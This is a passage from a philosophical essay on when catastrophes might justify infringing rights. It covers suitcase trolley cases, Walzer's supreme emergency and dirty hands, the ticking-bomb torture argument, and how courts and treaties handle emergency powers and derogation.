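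The good of future lives might also give people a reason to act without justifying the infringement of a right. Charlotte Unruh, for instance, argues against a moral duty to make the future go best. A government could then spend money on preventing extinction for the sake of later generations, but couldn't justify killing the woman for their sake. But a catastrophe exception requires only a permission to infringe the right, not a duty to produce the best future. Anyone who holds this view still has to explain why a good worth spending billions on has no weight at all against a constraint.

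### When the victim would die anyway

The immune woman would lose her whole life in the operation and gain nothing from it. Suppose instead that the virus will kill her next week along with the others, and the doctors can make the treatment only by killing her today. Nozick objected to sacrificing a person because he "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". The separateness-of-persons argument still applies here, because she gets no such good either, although she loses only a week of life.

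On a sliding scale this should lower the threshold, but it doesn't follow that her right disappears. Surgeons may not take the organs of a dying man an hour before his death, and Germany's constitutional court refused to treat the passengers of a hijacked aircraft as already lost. The prediction may also be wrong, in which case she would lose much more than a week.

In another version, the virus will certainly kill her unless doctors make the treatment. She has a 50% chance of surviving the operation, and if she does, the treatment will save her too. The operation therefore raises her chance of a long life from zero to 50%, so Nozick's complaint that one person is sacrificed for the benefit of others no longer fits. She can still object that nobody may cut her open without her consent, even for her own good. This objection is serious because competent adults may refuse operations that would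 save their lives. But it concerns her authority over her body, and an argument about uncompensated sacrifice doesn't support it. So if anyone may ever override a refusal, overriding hers should be easier to justify here than in the original case.

### People in suitcases

When nobody knows who the victim will be, an act that kills one person can improve everyone's chances of survival beforehand. Kowalczyk (2023) argues in *People in Suitcases* that such cases undermine constraints altogether.

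Aye, Bea and Cee are each shut in a suitcase. Two of the suitcases are on a railway track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that drops the footbridge suitcase onto the track, which will kill the person inside and save the other two. Pushing the lever reduces each person's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third.

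Pushing is in everyone's interest, as far as anyone can tell. Kowalczyk suggests that if Nozick's constraints protect people from uncompensated sacrifice, they should not apply here. They should apply if the suitcases are transparent and everyone can see that Aye is on the footbridge, because pushing is then plainly bad for Aye. Kowalczyk calls this view *ex-ante deontology*. On this view, we should do what gives everyone the best prospects, even if it harms some people to help others, but otherwise we should not harm people in that way.

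Ex-ante deontology runs into trouble when information arrives later. Suppose the lever is rusty, so you have to push it from 12:00 until the trolley arrives at 13:15. At 13:00 everyone will look out of their suitcases. The theory requires you to start, because at noon pushing is best for everyone. At 13:00 you see Aye on the footbridge and have to stop. Bea and Cee die, as they would have if you had done nothing, and Aye is mildly traumatised by nearly being killed.

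You might avoid this by anticipating your later choice and never starting. But suppose the lever works instantly and you can either push it at noon or wait until 13:00. If you push it at noon, the survivors will be traumatised by an hour of screaming. If you wait, you will see who is on the footbridge, and you know that you then won't push it. So you push it at noon to avoid finding out, and the survivors are worse off than if you had waited and then pushed it.

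The remaining option is to make a plan and stick to it. Thomson accepted something like this in *The Realm of Rights*, where she allowed an exception when a killing was once to the advantage of every member of a group and the only change since is that everyone now knows who will die. Kowalczyk objects that this makes the permissibility of killing depend on irrelevant history. If you foresaw in 1990 that Aye, Bea and Cee would be in danger in 2020, then on Thomson's view, whether you may push in 2020 could depend on whether you also foresaw who would be on the footbridge.

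Knowledge of who someone is also comes in degrees. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a post on Bentham's Bulldog, describes the philosopher Caspar Hare's example in which you see an ear sticking out of a crack in the footbridge suitcase. It is hard to believe that seeing a little more of the head could make pushing wrong.

Kowalczyk concludes that there is no stable compromise, so either you may not push even when the suitcases are closed, or you should push even when you can see Aye. To argue for pushing, Kowalczyk adds a second track with its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand. On that track, the footbridge suitcase will fall and stop the trolley. Swapping Aye's suitcase with the one in the matching position there cuts Aye's risk from two-thirds to one-third and affects nobody else. The same is true of then moving Bea, and then Cee. Once all three have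 moved, you have in effect pushed the lever. According to Kowalczyk, a deontologist who refuses cares more about how a death comes about than about the people in danger.

A deontologist could answer that ignorance doesn't change what the act will do to the person on the footbridge. Steuwer's *One by one* defends a form of contractualism that discounts complaints only by objective risk. The suitcases are already in place, so whoever is on the footbridge will certainly die if you push and certainly live if you don't. That person's complaint is therefore not discounted, even though nobody knows who they are. This is a principled reason not to push, but the same reasoning is less appealing in medicine. If a drug cures two-thirds of patients and kills those with a hidden allergy, a doctor may surely give it to a dying patient who wants the best chance of living, even if that patient turns out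 to have the allergy.

Consent offers another answer. If Aye, Bea and Cee can hear you, you can ask them, and if they all agree to the push, you aren't using the unlucky one against their will. An agreement made at noon is also more relevant to what you may do at 13:00 than ignorance at noon. But if Aye can withdraw consent on seeing the footbridge, the problem of stopping halfway returns, and if Aye can't, you may kill someone who is begging you not to.

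Kowalczyk also gives a case with no uncertainty, in which one of the victims would die anyway. Aye is on the footbridge, and Bea and Cee are about to die on the track. You can move Bea to the footbridge and drop her, which saves Cee and makes no difference to Bea or Aye. That seems better than doing nothing. But you would be using Bea to save Aye and Cee, when you could instead leave her safely on the footbridge and let them die. Aye then asks you to swap Bea for Cee and drop Cee, who is going to die anyway. The same reasoning leads next to dropping Aye, and then back to the start. So a deontologist can't simply say that you may use someone who is already doomed, since who is doomed depends on which alternatives you compare.

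The reasoning behind the closed suitcases also applies to the virus. Before the outbreak, nobody knows who will be immune. Each of 8 billion people has a 1 in 80 chance of being among the hundred million who will die. If a law authorised the operation, each would instead have a 1 in 8 billion chance of being the woman the doctors operate on. Everyone therefore has a strong interest in the law, and on Thomson's view the doctors could cite that interest after finding her.

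But the same reasoning would permit the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Before anyone falls ill, a rule allowing this also improves everyone's chances of survival, if we ignore the fear of hospitals it would cause. In the suitcase case, saving two people is enough. So an appeal to everyone's earlier interests doesn't support an exception specifically for catastrophes. Someone who would protect the surgeon's patient but still operate on the immune woman has to rely on the difference between five lives and a hundred million.

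## Supreme emergency, dirty hands and the ticking bomb

The doctors in the virus case hold no public office, but most people who have actually claimed a catastrophe exception were running a state. A government acts for people who depend on it for protection, so its leaders can't treat refusing to infringe rights as a private sacrifice. They also control much of the evidence that a catastrophe is coming and often gain from being believed.

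### Britain in 1940

The American political theorist Michael Walzer wrote the best-known defence of such a claim. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he holds that armies may not deliberately attack civilians, even in a just war, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind". An army about to lose a war over a border province does not qualify because the danger is not horrifying enough, nor does a country whose murderous neighbour might be able to conquer it in twenty years, because that danger is not imminent.

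In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Walzer answers that people often have a duty to accept risks, and perhaps to die, rather than strike at the innocent. He thinks leaders are in a different position because they may sacrifice themselves for the moral law but not their countrymen. Even so, what leaders may do depends on what defeat would bring, and lost territory or heavy indemnities would not justify striking at the innocent.

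Walzer believes that Britain met both conditions from the summer of 1940, after the fall of France, to the summer of 1942. A Nazi victory seemed close, and it would have meant massacre and enslavement. Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, and at night their crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. From late 1940 they aimed at city centres, and by early 1942 at residential districts, to break civilian morale. Walzer calls this a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil". He thinks a leader who had looked hard for alternatives had to make that wager.

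He insists that the German civilians kept their rights in full. To test whether readers agree, he asks them to imagine that the plan had required deliberately slaughtering French civilians under occupation. Many people would find that harder to accept, but French civilians had no stronger claim not to be killed than German civilians did.

By July 1942 Churchill himself was writing that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. But the bombers kept attacking cities until the spring of 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died after the emergency had passed. Defenders of the later raids said the bombing would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument, both for those raids and for Hiroshima. He argues that Japan never posed a threat like the Nazis', and that the casualties expected from an invasion stemmed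 from the American demand for unconditional surrender.

John Rawls defended a similar exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought it covered Britain at least until the Soviet Union repelled the first German assault in 1941, and arguably until the battle of Stalingrad ended in early 1943. He agreed that it never covered the bombing of Japan. But he described the stakes differently, as civilised life everywhere and the place of constitutional democracy in European history, so a tyranny facing destruction presumably could not appeal to them.

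The early raids are an awkward example for both of them. According to a 1941 study that Walzer cites, about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or about two in nine of all the planes sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. It is hard to be confident that such a force made the difference between defeat and survival, and Walzer declines to estimate the probability. But if the evil is immeasurable, any chance of preventing it would seem to justify the wager. Enormous estimates of future lives raised the same problem for expected-value thresholds.

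Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, therefore adds a third condition, that there must be very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will work and that nothing else will. Without such reasons, he says, even a desperate government must not attack them. He thinks the bombing of German cities was indefensible throughout.

### Why a nation, and who decides

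Walzer doesn't extend the exemption to individuals. Someone fleeing a murderer may fight him but may not save herself by killing a bystander. Walzer doubts that nations are exempt because they contain more people, since large nations would then be entitled to do more than small ones. He also denies that a community has transcendent value. He ends by saying that people can bear the occasional murder of individuals, but that the enslavement or massacre of whole peoples would make the world "literally unbearable".

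Suppose one danger threatens a nation of 400,000 people and another threatens 400,000 people scattered across the world, who share no language or history. Both would kill the same number, yet only the first seems to count as a supreme emergency. Primoratz defends giving some weight to the difference. He quotes a later essay in which Walzer says a people can lose its "ongoingness", the way of life that links its dead members to those not yet born.

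That would be a real loss, much as human extinction may be worse than the deaths it involves. But the civilians whom the threatened nation kills belong to another nation. They could reasonably ask why they should die for a foreign way of life if they needn't die to save an equal number of strangers. The loss of a community could make a catastrophe worse, but it is hard to see why a catastrophe must involve such a loss.

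The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer's view favours states. He argues that if a government may kill civilians to save a political community, an insurgent group defending a stateless people should have the same permission. Coady would rather give it to nobody than extend it to such groups. Primoratz extends it to stateless peoples, but allows it only when a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land, not just the loss of political independence.

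Leaders also have a poor record of recognising a supreme emergency. The doctrine takes its name from Churchill, who used the phrase while urging the government to mine the waters of neutral Norway and cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle. Britain laid the mines on April 8, 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore shipments continued. Walzer calls the plan expediency and says that Churchill overrode Norway's rights "at the first minute rather than the last".

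Stephen Nathanson, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, points out that many Americans would have found the phrase apt after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which did not come close to threatening the nation's existence. Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States as an ultimate threat too. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether the doctrine applies neutrally, so that our enemies could use it as well. Nazi propaganda told Germans that the Allies meant to exterminate them. A German who believed it would have thought his country met both of Walzer's conditions.

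Brian Orend says that killing civilians in a supreme emergency is always wrong, but that terror can excuse leaders who do it, as it might excuse a man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that this misdescribes how governments decide. Churchill and his advisers worked through committees and memoranda, and a minister overcome by terror would have had to withdraw.

Nathanson concludes that the ban on attacking civilians should be absolute, because people will misuse any exception. But a group facing extermination could fairly answer that others' likely misuse is a poor reason for its members to die. The record of misuse is better evidence that leaders shouldn't be the only judges of their own emergencies.

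### Right and still guilty

Walzer thinks that leaders who rightly override the rights of the innocent are guilty of a crime. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, had already introduced this idea, known as the problem of dirty hands, with the example of a leader whose forces have captured a rebel. The rebel knows, or probably knows, where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and they will go off within twenty-four hours. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the residents. Walzer says that the leader does what he ought to do but also does wrong, and should feel guilty. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, begin their survey of the debate with Walzer's remark about the moral politician, that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". Such a politician gets his hands dirty, which someone who was only moral would not do,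 and he doesn't pretend that they are clean, as a mere politician would.

The hiker who broke into the cabin has nothing to confess once he has paid for the furniture, but Walzer's leader is still guilty even if he compensates the rebel. Nagel also thought that a person might have no innocent course, but he didn't say which wrong to choose. Walzer says the leader should choose the torture and then accept the guilt.

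This sounds contradictory, and Primoratz thinks it is needlessly so. On his view, two moral requirements conflict, the weightier one settles what to do, and the other remains as a reason for regret. He complains that Walzer never explains what separates dirty hands from any other serious moral conflict. Stephen de Wijze answers that in dirty-hands cases someone else's wickedness has forced the choice, so that the leader furthers an evil project. By that test, Abrams, whom terrorists order to torture his mother, would have dirty hands if he obeyed, but doctors who killed the immune woman to stop a natural virus would not.

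The best evidence for Walzer's view is that most people would distrust a leader who ordered torture and slept soundly afterwards. This doesn't prove that such leaders are guilty, since it may be useful for them to feel guilty even if they acted rightly. Walzer's proposal makes more sense as a demand for public accounting. In the 1973 essay he noted that the state punishes people who break the law for moral reasons, but usually nobody punishes leaders who break moral rules for reasons of state. After the war Britain denied Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the honours it gave other commanders. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to praise the crews' courage and admit that the bombing was wrong. Since Churchill never did, Walzer thinks the snub to Harris did a little to reaffirm the rules, though it left the blame with a subordinate.

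Dirty hands also requires much lower stakes than supreme emergency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out, the torture in the 1973 essay would save hundreds of people, whereas a supreme emergency threatens whole peoples. In another of Walzer's early examples, a good politician bribes a corrupt ward boss to deliver votes, and no catastrophe threatens. So a person can accept that politicians sometimes have to do wrong without having a theory of catastrophe.

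### The ticking bomb, premise by premise

In Walzer's example, a captive probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Later writers replaced the bombs with a single nuclear device under a city and assumed the captive definitely knows where it is. The ticking-bomb argument now usually has five premises.

1. A bomb exists and will kill a great many people.
2. The captive knows where it is.
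3. Torture will make him reveal the location in time.
4. Nothing else will.
5. Time is short.

Anyone who accepts all five and still refuses to allow torture has to let the city be destroyed. As Scheppele describes the argument in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, once someone admits she would torture in this case, she can't say she never would, and the debate moves on to how many lives are enough to justify it. Scheppele, who thinks torture is always wrong, found only one writer who had used the example without going on to justify torture in some cases. Those who used it to justify torture include General Albano Harguindeguy, who helped run the Argentine military's campaign of torture and murder. He asked his critics to suppose that a bomb would kill two hundred Argentines in an apartment building within ten or twenty minutes.

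Interrogators rarely know that even one of these premises is true. They are more likely to have reports of a plot than proof of a bomb. If they are 70% sure that each captive knows something, about three in ten of the people they torture will know nothing, and those people can't end the pain by telling the truth. A captive who does know can lie. The fifth premise supports the fourth, since slower methods need time. But it weakens the third, because the captive only has to hold out or mislead his interrogators until the bomb explodes. Nobody can check the fourth premise even afterwards, because nobody learns what patient questioning would have produced.

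Some invented numbers show how the doubts combine. Suppose the probability that the bomb exists is 0.9. If it does, the probability that the captive knows its location is 0.7. If he knows, the probability that torture will get the truth out of him in time is 0.3, and if it would, the probability that nothing else would have worked is 0.8. The probability that torture saves people who would otherwise have died is then

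0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.1512,

or about 15%. If the bomb would kill a million people, torture still saves about 150,000 in expectation. In Harguindeguy's building it saves about 30. So uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument when a whole city is at stake, but it greatly weakens the smaller cases that governments are more likely to meet.

Kutz observes in *Torture, Necessity and Existential Politics* that agreement disappears as soon as anyone relaxes a premise, for instance by allowing that the bomb may be a hoax, the police may have the wrong man, or the suspect may lie. Henry Shue made the related point in "Torture in Dreamland" (2006) that the example *idealises*, by adding advantages that real interrogators lack, such as the right captive and a prompt, truthful answer, and *abstracts*, by leaving out the organisation that torture requires. David Luban similarly objects that the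 real choice is between certain agony and a mere possibility of learning something useful, but the example replaces it with an imaginary choice between a guilty man's pain and hundreds of innocent lives.

Defenders of the example can reasonably reply that philosophers invent cases to remove distracting details, and Jeff McMahan says in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* that this one is more realistic than most. If torture is wrong whatever the consequences, it is wrong even when all five premises are true, and an absolutist should say so. McMahan also notes that uncertainty affects every kind of defensive harm. A police officer who shoots a gunman might be mistaken about him, yet few people conclude that the police may never shoot. He concedes that the risk of error is generally much greater with torture, but says that this is only a difference of degree.

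### The terrorist and his child

McMahan thinks both sides usually misunderstand what the ticking-bomb example shows. Suppose the captive has planted no bomb but has ordered his men to torture one innocent person at a secret location, and the only way to find the location is to torture the captive. McMahan thinks this could be permissible even if the captive had to suffer more than the victim would. Since there is no catastrophe, the captive's liability must be what justifies the torture. He has made it unavoidable that somebody will suffer, and justice requires that he be the one who does.

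Shue argued in 1978 that torture differs from killing in combat because it attacks someone who is already defenceless. McMahan replies in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) that a helpless person can still sustain a threat, for example a poisoner who refuses to hand over the only antidote. David Sussman objects that torture has a distinctive evil, because it turns the victim's own will against him and makes him an accomplice in his own violation. McMahan answers that the terrorist can stop the torture at any moment by doing what he is already obliged to do. This is persuasive only if the interrogators have the right man and he knows what they are asking.

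A better test of the catastrophe exception is a case in which torturing the terrorist's small child in front of him would break his will sooner. The child isn't morally liable to any harm, so saving one person could not justify the torture. McMahan reports that most people would allow it if the stakes were high enough, as when the bomb threatens a city with a million other children. But he knows of no actual case of torture in which the stakes came close to justifying the torture of an innocent person.

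Liability also affects who bears the risk of a mistake. If interrogators torture a man who turns out to have no connection with terrorism, they have infringed his rights, however reasonable their suspicions were. McMahan contrasts him with a man whom independent witnesses filmed throwing a grenade into a school bus. If that man turns out to know of no further plot, McMahan thinks he may have no complaint, since his own crimes made the suspicion reasonable. This goes too far, because his crimes make him liable to force that would stop his attacks, but less clearly to torture over a plot that doesn't exist.

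### From one act to an institution

Even if one act of torture would be permissible, it doesn't follow that a government may prepare to torture. An improvised act in an emergency can be judged on the facts of that case. But torture is likely to work only if someone has already trained interrogators, bought equipment and drawn up procedures. Luban stresses that the people involved will form a profession with its own habits and loyalties. A government that sets up such a profession is responsible for everything its members are likely to do, including their mistakes.

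The lawyer Alan Dershowitz accepts that officials will torture in an emergency even if the law forbids it, and concludes that they should need a judge's warrant. He hopes this would make torture rarer and leave someone accountable for it. The argument is serious, because a ban that everyone expects officials to break may only lead them to torture in secret. But Charles Fried observes in *Heaven* that the George W. Bush administration did something similar. Its highest officials approved particular techniques for a few prisoners, which was surely a stricter requirement than a magistrate's signature, and the abuse spread anyway.

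Kutz distinguishes two claims in a 2002 Justice Department memorandum that defended harsh interrogation. *Micro-necessity* is the claim that an official may torture when this is the only likely way to prevent a nearly certain and greater harm. *Macro-necessity* is the claim that the president may authorise torture whenever he judges that national security needs it. The ticking bomb case supports at most micro-necessity. Macro-necessity drops the conditions that made micro-necessity plausible, since it doesn't require that a particular bomb exist or that anyone besides the president agree that it does.

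Waldron objects to any legal permission to torture, however narrow. In "Torture and Positive Law" (2005) he argues that the ban on torture stands for modern law's general commitment not to rule people through brutality. Rules against police violence and coerced confessions depend on the same commitment, so an exception would damage them too. Defenders of torture warrants could answer that allowing killing in self-defence has not made the law murderous. But killing in self-defence doesn't involve officials keeping a prisoner in their power and hurting him until he gives in.

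McMahan, who thinks torture can be morally justified, also wants the law to ban it without exception. He shares the familiar worry that officials would misuse an exception, and adds that governments with unjust aims have used torture far more often than those with just aims. A country that allows itself to torture also can't persuade worse governments to stop. He compares the ban to gun control, which may occasionally leave someone defenceless against an armed criminal but makes people safer overall. If officials refrain from torture and a bomb then explodes, he would tell them that they acted rightly on the evidence they had and were unlucky.

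Shue argued in 1978 that torture should remain illegal even for an official who really does face a ticking bomb, so that anyone who thinks it is the least evil available must defend the act in court. Kutz would go further and stop looking for a justification. He distinguishes necessity as a fact from necessity as a justification, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. According to Williams, most ancient Greeks thought slavery was necessary but not just, while Aristotle tried to prove that it was also just, which was worse. In the same way, Kutz says, people may find that their principles give way in an extreme case without writing a new principle that permits it. This guards against turning emergencies into policy, but an official can't decide whether to give the order by predicting that her principles will give way. Shue's proposal is more useful because under it she knows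 what she will have to prove.

### Does one exception turn rights into weights?

Many people resist conceding the extreme case because they fear the concession would show that the right against torture was only ever a heavy weight. If someone would torture to save a thousand people but not fewer, she seems to value not torturing at exactly a thousand lives, and only the number is left to dispute. Sanchez (2006), in *When Is a Side Constraint Not a Side Constraint?*, recalls hearing Ronald Dworkin concede that torture might be right if a nuclear bomb were about to destroy Manhattan. Bill Galston, a political philosopher in the audience, pointed out that Dworkin was now balancing consequences after all.

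Sanchez replies that deliberation doesn't always mean weighing reasons on one scale. Someone choosing between a night out and a quiet evening can compare how much she would enjoy each, but larger life decisions are partly about which scale to use. Similarly, a person might treat rights as constraints in nearly every situation and count lives only in an extreme one. She need not have been secretly counting lives before, and changing scales doesn't make either of them the real one.

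Sanchez admits that he has no procedure for choosing the scale, and presumably the choice depends partly on the number of lives. His reply therefore doesn't explain where a threshold lies. But it does answer the claim that anyone who concedes the Manhattan case must accept an expected-value calculation about thirty people in an apartment building. Someone can concede that case and still hold that an interrogator who starts such a calculation in an ordinary case has already gone wrong.

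### What size and probability leave out

These debates suggest four conditions for a catastrophe exception besides the size of the disaster and its probability.

*Necessity* requires that no less harmful act would work. An estimate of how much an act reduces the risk partly accounts for this. If another treatment has a 95% chance of stopping the virus, killing the immune woman can add at most five percentage points. But necessity also requires people to look for alternatives before making the estimate, and neither Churchill in the Norwegian affair nor most torturers seem to have done so.

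*Imminence* matters mainly because time brings alternatives, as it did for Britain after 1941. But requiring the deaths themselves to be imminent can give the wrong answer. Suppose the virus will not kill anyone for two years, but the doctors can use the woman's tissue only this week. Waiting would forfeit the last chance to prevent the deaths. The condition is more plausible if it requires that this be the last real opportunity to act, though officials who want to act early will often say that it is.

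*Likely success* requires good evidence that the infringement will work. Even overwhelming evidence of danger doesn't meet this condition, because the remedy may still be a guess. Walzer accepted more doubt about whether bombing would work because a Nazi victory would be so horrific. Primoratz's stricter condition is better, because the bombing kills people whether or not the plan succeeds.

The last condition is a *competent judge*, someone with access to the evidence and the authority to decide, who must answer for the decision to people who don't share an interest in approving it. A cabinet that reviews its own emergency in secret doesn't meet this condition, and neither do the doctors. If they alone decide that the operation is necessary, the woman has to trust the people who want to operate on her. A court or legislature could test their evidence, but a fast-moving virus might leave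 no time for a hearing. The doctors would then have to decide for themselves and submit to judgment after the woman's death, when it would be too late to save her.

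## Emergency powers in law and in practice

Most countries have written some version of the catastrophe exception into law. Their constitutions and treaties define an emergency in advance, list the rights officials may suspend, and usually require someone else to review the decision.

### Which rights a state may suspend

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966. Article 4 allows derogation, which is a state's lawful, declared and temporary suspension of some of its human rights duties during a public emergency. A state may derogate only on these conditions:

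- The emergency threatens the life of the nation.
- The government has officially proclaimed it.
- The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- The measures don't discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and they respect the state's other duties under international law.

The government must also tell the other states which duties it has suspended and why. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 29* (2001), the government's "predominant objective" must be to return to normal, with full respect for the covenant's rights.

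These phrases are vague, and governments had often declared emergencies as a pretext for repression. In 1984, 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, to define the conditions more precisely. Under the resulting *Siracusa Principles* (American Association for the International Commission of Jurists), a danger threatens the life of the nation only if it affects the whole population and threatens people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone don't qualify.

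The principles include most of the conditions that philosophers place on a catastrophe exception. A state may not derogate if ordinary restrictions would be enough, and officials must assess the need for each measure separately. They may act only against an actual or imminent danger, not "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The legislature must review the measures promptly and at regular intervals, people affected must be able to challenge them, and the government's judgment is not conclusive. The principles do not explicitly require that a measure be likely to work, though a useless measure can hardly be strictly necessary.

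When the emergency ends, the state must restore all rights in full and compensate anyone who has suffered injustice. This duty to compensate is narrower than the one moral residue implies. Thomson would say that a state owes something even to people whose rights it permissibly infringed, but those people might not count as having suffered an injustice.

Even in an emergency, no state may derogate from the rights to life, to recognition as a person before the law, and to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Nor may it derogate from the bans on torture, slavery, medical experimentation without consent, imprisonment for contractual debt, and retroactive criminal punishment. The experts at Siracusa ruled out suspending any of these "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation".

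So under the law, some rights can be overridden past a threshold and others are absolute. A government could confine a man carrying the virus, but it could not suspend the immune woman's right to life. Its lawyers might point out that the covenant forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and argue that killing one person to save a hundred million is not arbitrary. But that reading would bring back the exception that Article 4 excludes.

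Rights may be divided this way partly because a state can give people back the freedom to travel or assemble, but not their lives. This can't be the whole reason, since a state could restore freedom of religion as easily as freedom of assembly.

Governments often don't need to derogate. The covenant lets them limit certain rights even in normal times, for reasons such as public health, if the limits are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Britain, France, Germany and Italy imposed pandemic lockdowns without derogating.

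### Interrogators, hijacked aircraft and detainees

In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court had to decide whether the ticking-bomb argument gave interrogators any legal authority. The country's security service had been shaking suspects violently, forcing them to crouch on the tips of their toes, and tying them to a small, tilted chair with a sack over the head and loud music playing. The government argued that these methods had prevented bombings, and it relied on the criminal defence of necessity, which protects people who commit an offence to avert serious harm.

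All nine judges held that the methods were unlawful. The court's president, Aharon Barak, reasoned that the defence of necessity concerns one person's response to an unforeseen event, and that a court judges that response afterwards, so officials can't turn the defence into standing instructions. But an interrogator on trial might still use it. The danger could count as imminent even if the bomb was not due to explode for days or weeks, as long as the explosion was certain and nothing else would prevent it.

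The ruling resembles Henry Shue's proposal that anyone who tortures in a true emergency should have to defend the act in court. This approach works only if prosecutors bring charges. By the early 2020s the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the case, counted more than a thousand complaints against interrogators since 2001 and no indictments. If interrogators never have to defend themselves in court, the excuse has much the same effect as the permission the judges refused to give.

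In February 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the defence minister's power to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was going to use to kill people, if nothing else would stop it. Parliament had created this power after a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt in 2003 and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The court held that the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this way. It also held that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

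Defenders of the law replied that the passengers were going to die anyway, that people who board a plane accept the risk, and that those on board had become part of the weapon. The judges answered that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains, that presumed consent was an unrealistic fiction, and that calling the passengers part of a weapon only showed how far the law treated them as things. They also noted that officials on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening in the cabin.

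The judges said that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would violate neither the right to life nor human dignity, but the law could not authorise this either because of the limit on military weapons. Attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back, so the state respects them as agents when it holds them to their choice. This distinguishes people who are liable from people who aren't, regardless of how many people are on the ground.

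A less familiar passage of the judgment addresses some lawyers' argument that citizens must sacrifice their lives if this is the only way to save the state from an attack meant to destroy it. The judges said they did not have to decide whether this duty exists, because a hijacked aircraft does not threaten to abolish the constitutional order. They upheld the constraint in the case before them but, like Nozick, left open whether it would hold in a catastrophe.

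In Britain, the dispute was over whether a measure fitted the emergency. After September 11, 2001, the government derogated from the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a clause much like Article 4. It did so to hold foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them because they might face torture at home. Nine detainees challenged this in *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, and in December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found for them by eight to one.

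Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, considered this a largely political question, on which courts should give great weight to the views of ministers and Parliament. But he and the majority held that the emergency did not strictly require this kind of detention. Some British citizens posed a similar threat, and the government dealt with them without locking them up. Detainees were also free to leave for any country that would accept them, and one had gone free in France. It was odd to allow this if he was too dangerous to be at liberty in London.

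Lord Hoffmann alone denied that there was an emergency in the relevant sense, because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation. He thought the real threat to it came from "laws such as these". The judges quashed the derogation and declared the detention power incompatible with the convention. In 2005 Parliament replaced the detention power with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and could also apply to British citizens.

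The US Supreme Court had been much less willing to examine the government's reasons in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). During the Second World War the army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, to leave their homes on the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. The Court upheld, by six to three, the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California who had refused to leave. Justice Hugo Black wrote that judges must subject racial restrictions to "the most rigid scrutiny", but he accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal.

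Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that a military order lasts no longer than the emergency, but a judgment approving it becomes a principle of law that lies about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Waldron and others make much the same argument against legalizing torture.

In 1983 a federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had kept evidence from the Supreme Court, including naval intelligence's conclusion that the government could deal with the few disloyal people individually. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but he did so in *Trump v. Hawaii*, where the majority deferred to the president on national security and upheld his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s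 logic.

Both the Law Lords and the American justices largely accepted that there was an emergency. The Law Lords still found the detention unlawful because the government detained foreigners but not citizens who posed the same threat. The American justices could have made a similar comparison, because the army did not remove German and Italian Americans from the coast as a group. A court can often see that a measure doesn't fit the government's own account of a danger, even when it can't estimate how large the danger is.

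### Did lockdowns infringe anyone's rights?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments ordered stay-at-home restrictions for billions of people, very few of whom had done anything to make themselves liable to restraint. Defenders of lockdown could say that the state permissibly infringed these people's right to go out, or that nobody has a right to spread a deadly disease.

Michael Huemer took the second position in March 2020. He argued that anyone who may be carrying a dangerous disease imposes a risk of physical harm on the people they meet. If the risk is unreasonable, those people may protect themselves by force, and they may delegate this task to a state, if states are legitimate at all. The libertarian economist Walter Block accepted the principle but thought libertarians couldn't apply it until researchers knew how dangerous the virus was.

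Whether this argument succeeds depends on how we classify people who might be infected but aren't. Suppose one person in a hundred is infectious and nobody knows who. If the facts determine who counts as a threat, ninety-nine of every hundred people under lockdown are bystanders, and the state infringes their rights. If the evidence determines this, everyone under lockdown imposes a small risk, like Nozick's driver with epilepsy, and the state may perhaps restrict them all if it compensates those it disadvantages. Huemer needs the evidence-based view, which is reasonable for a disease that people spread without symptoms, but it allows the state to confine many harmless people.

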